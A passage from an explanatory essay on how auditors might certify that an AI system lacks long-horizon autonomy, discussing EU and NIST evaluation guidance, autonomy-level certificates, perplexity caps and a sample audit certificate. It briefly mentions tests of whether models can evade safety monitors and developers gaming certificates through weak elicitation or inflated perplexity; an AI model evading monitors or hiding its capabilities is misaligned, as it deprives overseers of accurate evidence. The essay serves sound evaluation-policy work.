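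Sceptics such as Barnett and Thiergart want the burden put on the provider, but the legal question is easier than theirs in one respect. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a provider doesn't need to establish an absolute upper bound. It can run leading models on the same battery. If they complete 200 of the 600 tasks and its own model completes none, that is good evidence that its model is behind in long independent work. If the leading models also complete none, the 600 failures don't show whether its model is behind. The provider would also have to show that it had tried as hard with its own model as with the others, and compare them on abilities besides autonomy.

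Once a model is in the class, its provider must evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Signing the EU's code of practice is one way to show compliance. The code's Safety and Security Chapter requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, so they can't rely on a fixed battery alone. This testing is meant to uncover unexpected behaviour, the boundaries of the model's capabilities and emergent properties. It is closer to free exploration than to grading a month-long job, although testers could do both at once.

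According to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the chapter also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the 600 tasks, internal validity would mean that the failures came from the system, not a broken grader. External validity would mean that the failures carried over to real work, and reproducibility would mean that another team could get the same failures. *Bench-2-CoP* found nothing on self-replication in its sample of public benchmark questions, which suggests that popular question sets alone wouldn't be enough.

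The chapter normally requires independent external evaluators as well. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter for autonomy, because few organisations can run week-long tasks on a leading model.

### American guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide opened for comment in January 2026. Its voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks to fit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. According to Executive Gov, the draft advises evaluators to report uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising.

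An auditor who followed this advice would sign off on the rate claim but not the ceiling claim. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes another gap, between agents' benchmark scores and their reliability in use. This gap matters most to businesses deciding whether to rely on an agent. It matters less to an auditor certifying that a system lacks an ability, because an agent that is unreliable in use may still succeed often enough to cause harm.

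The international network's guidance for outside evaluators builds on NIST's draft. It recommends defining precisely, before testing, what an evaluation measures and excludes, because this limits the claims evaluators can make afterwards. A certificate of inability depends on evaluating agents on long tasks and on interpreting the results, but the network leaves both out of scope. It refers readers to other guides for evaluations on long tasks. An auditor who follows the guidance fully still has no official way to interpret 600 failures.

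### Autonomy certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a certificate with a different purpose. An outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The five levels describe the user's role:

| Level | The user is | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
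| 2 | A collaborator | The user and the agent share planning and work |
| 3 | A consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | An approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or the action is risky |
| 5 | An observer | The user can watch the agent or switch it off |

The body could choose a level by finding the least human involvement the agent needs to reach a set pass rate. Suppose the system that failed all 600 tasks alone completes 40% of them when a person answers its questions. If the required rate is 40%, the system might get a certificate for level 3. The certificate is more informative than a score of zero because it shows how much help the system needs to reach the required rate.

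The scheme also gives developers a reason to elicit capabilities well, because they must show that a more autonomous agent can do the work before they get permission to sell it. If they instead wanted a certificate of inability, they would benefit from poor elicitation.

A level 3 certificate limits how an agent may be used. It doesn't show that the agent couldn't operate at level 5 if someone removed the requests for help. It protects people only if somebody enforces the limit, so it belongs more with control arguments than with inability arguments.

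### One number in place of a battery

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed tracking AI progress with a measure that requires no tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model does this. If *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, then over *n* fragments:

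perplexity = exp(−(log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the model's pretraining loss because developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal: companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

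Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the figures cover 13 models, all measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Perplexity appeals to auditors because it is reliable. It doesn't depend on a scaffold, a token budget or the testers' skill, and an auditor with access to the model could quickly recalculate it on fresh text. But its relevance to autonomy is limited, because it is measured before the training that teaches a model to work as an agent.

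#### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's loss curve and argued against relying on loss alone. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
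| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores span 22 points. On Epoch AI's public scale, five points once meant roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If Anthropic's version is similar, 22 points would be about a 21-fold difference in task length. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The scores of three Claude Sonnet models also rose from 130 to 140, though their losses were nearly equal.

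Conversely, a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which had a worse loss but a higher score. A certificate of inability needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although they came out almost three years apart. An auditor who relied on perplexity would have reached much the same conclusion about both. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, but adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different data and divide text into fragments differently.

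Kaplan also worries that developers might respond to a cap by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, or by using the time to find better training methods. Faisal reports that Kaplan would instead combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would have the same problems as test batteries, since the Epoch index is built from benchmark scores.

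#### Progress at fixed perplexity

How much would a cap on perplexity slow AI down? On 30 November, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published an estimate based on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date:

score = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

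The coefficient *c* measures how fast scores rise among models of equal perplexity. It was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the leading open models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second (interval 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov isn't sure it carries over, particularly if a cap left later training and extra computing at the time of use as the only ways to improve a model. Developers would then probably work harder on both, and scores at a fixed perplexity might rise faster than they did without a cap. A company could also raise its model's perplexity on purpose. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may be as capable as any other. But the estimate was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity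 on code, web text or other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its curve.

Halving the pace might be worthwhile policy, but it isn't enough for a certificate. By Epoch AI's old conversion, 6.9 points a year is about a 2.6-fold annual increase in task length. A bound based on perplexity would be out of date within a year even if perplexity didn't change.

The EU's computation threshold is also a single number, but the Act uses it more cautiously. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be highly capable. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer, so falling below the threshold doesn't clear a model. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Faisal reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took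 fewer than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator who treated models below California's threshold as safe would have cleared some of the most capable models in the world.

### Two certificates for 600 failures

Here is a certificate that an auditor might be tempted to sign for the imaginary battery:

> We tested System X on 600 demanding tasks in 12 fields. It completed none of them. We certify that System X lacks broad autonomy and cannot carry out long tasks without human help.

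The first two sentences may be true, but they don't support the third. An auditor who had taken more care over the testing could sign this instead:

> Before testing, we compiled a list of 30,000 tasks that each take a human expert about a working week, with 2,500 in each of 12 fields (Annex A). We drew 50 at random from each field. Between 1 September and 20 November 2026, System X (version 3.1) attempted each of these 600 tasks once with each of two scaffolds (Annex B). It had a command line, a web browser, up to 1 billion tokens per attempt and no human help. We used a version without safety training. It completed none of the tasks. A stronger model completed 204 of them under the same conditions. We examined the attempts at 60 randomly chosen tasks and found no faults in the tasks or grading. We conclude, with 95% confidence, that System X completes fewer than 0.7% of the sound tasks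 on this list under these conditions, giving each field equal weight. We express no opinion on whether it can ever complete such a task, or on other work, larger budgets, other tools and scaffolds, or further training. The developer supplied the model and the computing, but did not choose the tasks, grade the attempts or edit this certificate. We signed this certificate on 1 December 2026. It expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if anyone retrains the model, gives it new tools or raises its token limit above 1 billion.

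Most readers would take "lacks broad autonomy" as a claim about the most the system can do, so the second certificate instead gives a rate and lists the tasks and conditions the rate applies to.

If the tasks are drawn at random from a list, another auditor could draw a fresh sample and check the rate. The rate also depends on weighting the tasks equally, so a company that uses the system only for accounting would care about a different average.

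If the auditor states the scaffolds, tools and budget, readers can see whether their own situation resembles the test. A company that plans to use 10 billion tokens on each task can tell that the certificate doesn't cover it. Testing the version without safety training keeps refusals from being mistaken for inability, and the stronger model's 204 successes show that at least a third of the tasks were possible under the test conditions.

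The limit is 0.7% rather than 0.5% because the auditor allows for faults that the random check may have missed. The auditor keeps the total chance of error at 5% by splitting it equally between the check and the success rate. After 60 clean results, up to about 35 of the 600 tasks could still be faulty. The other 565 failures give a limit of about 0.65%, which the auditor rounds up.

The auditor does not say that the system can never complete such a task, because a success rate of 0.7% would produce about seven successes in 1,000 attempts. A regulator worried about a single success would need other evidence, such as limits on who can use the system and records of what they do with it. The sentence about the developer's role lets readers judge the auditor's independence, although they would also want to know who paid for the audit.

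The expiry date is partly a judgement. The test results won't change, but people will find better scaffolds, and the tested conditions will look less and less like real use. The triggers cover changes that could come before that date. Retraining is the most important, since Ivanov's open models improved by several points a year without any improvement in perplexity. A developer could keep the same base model, train it further for a few weeks and sell it under the same name. The 600 failures would then be results for a system that nobody was using.
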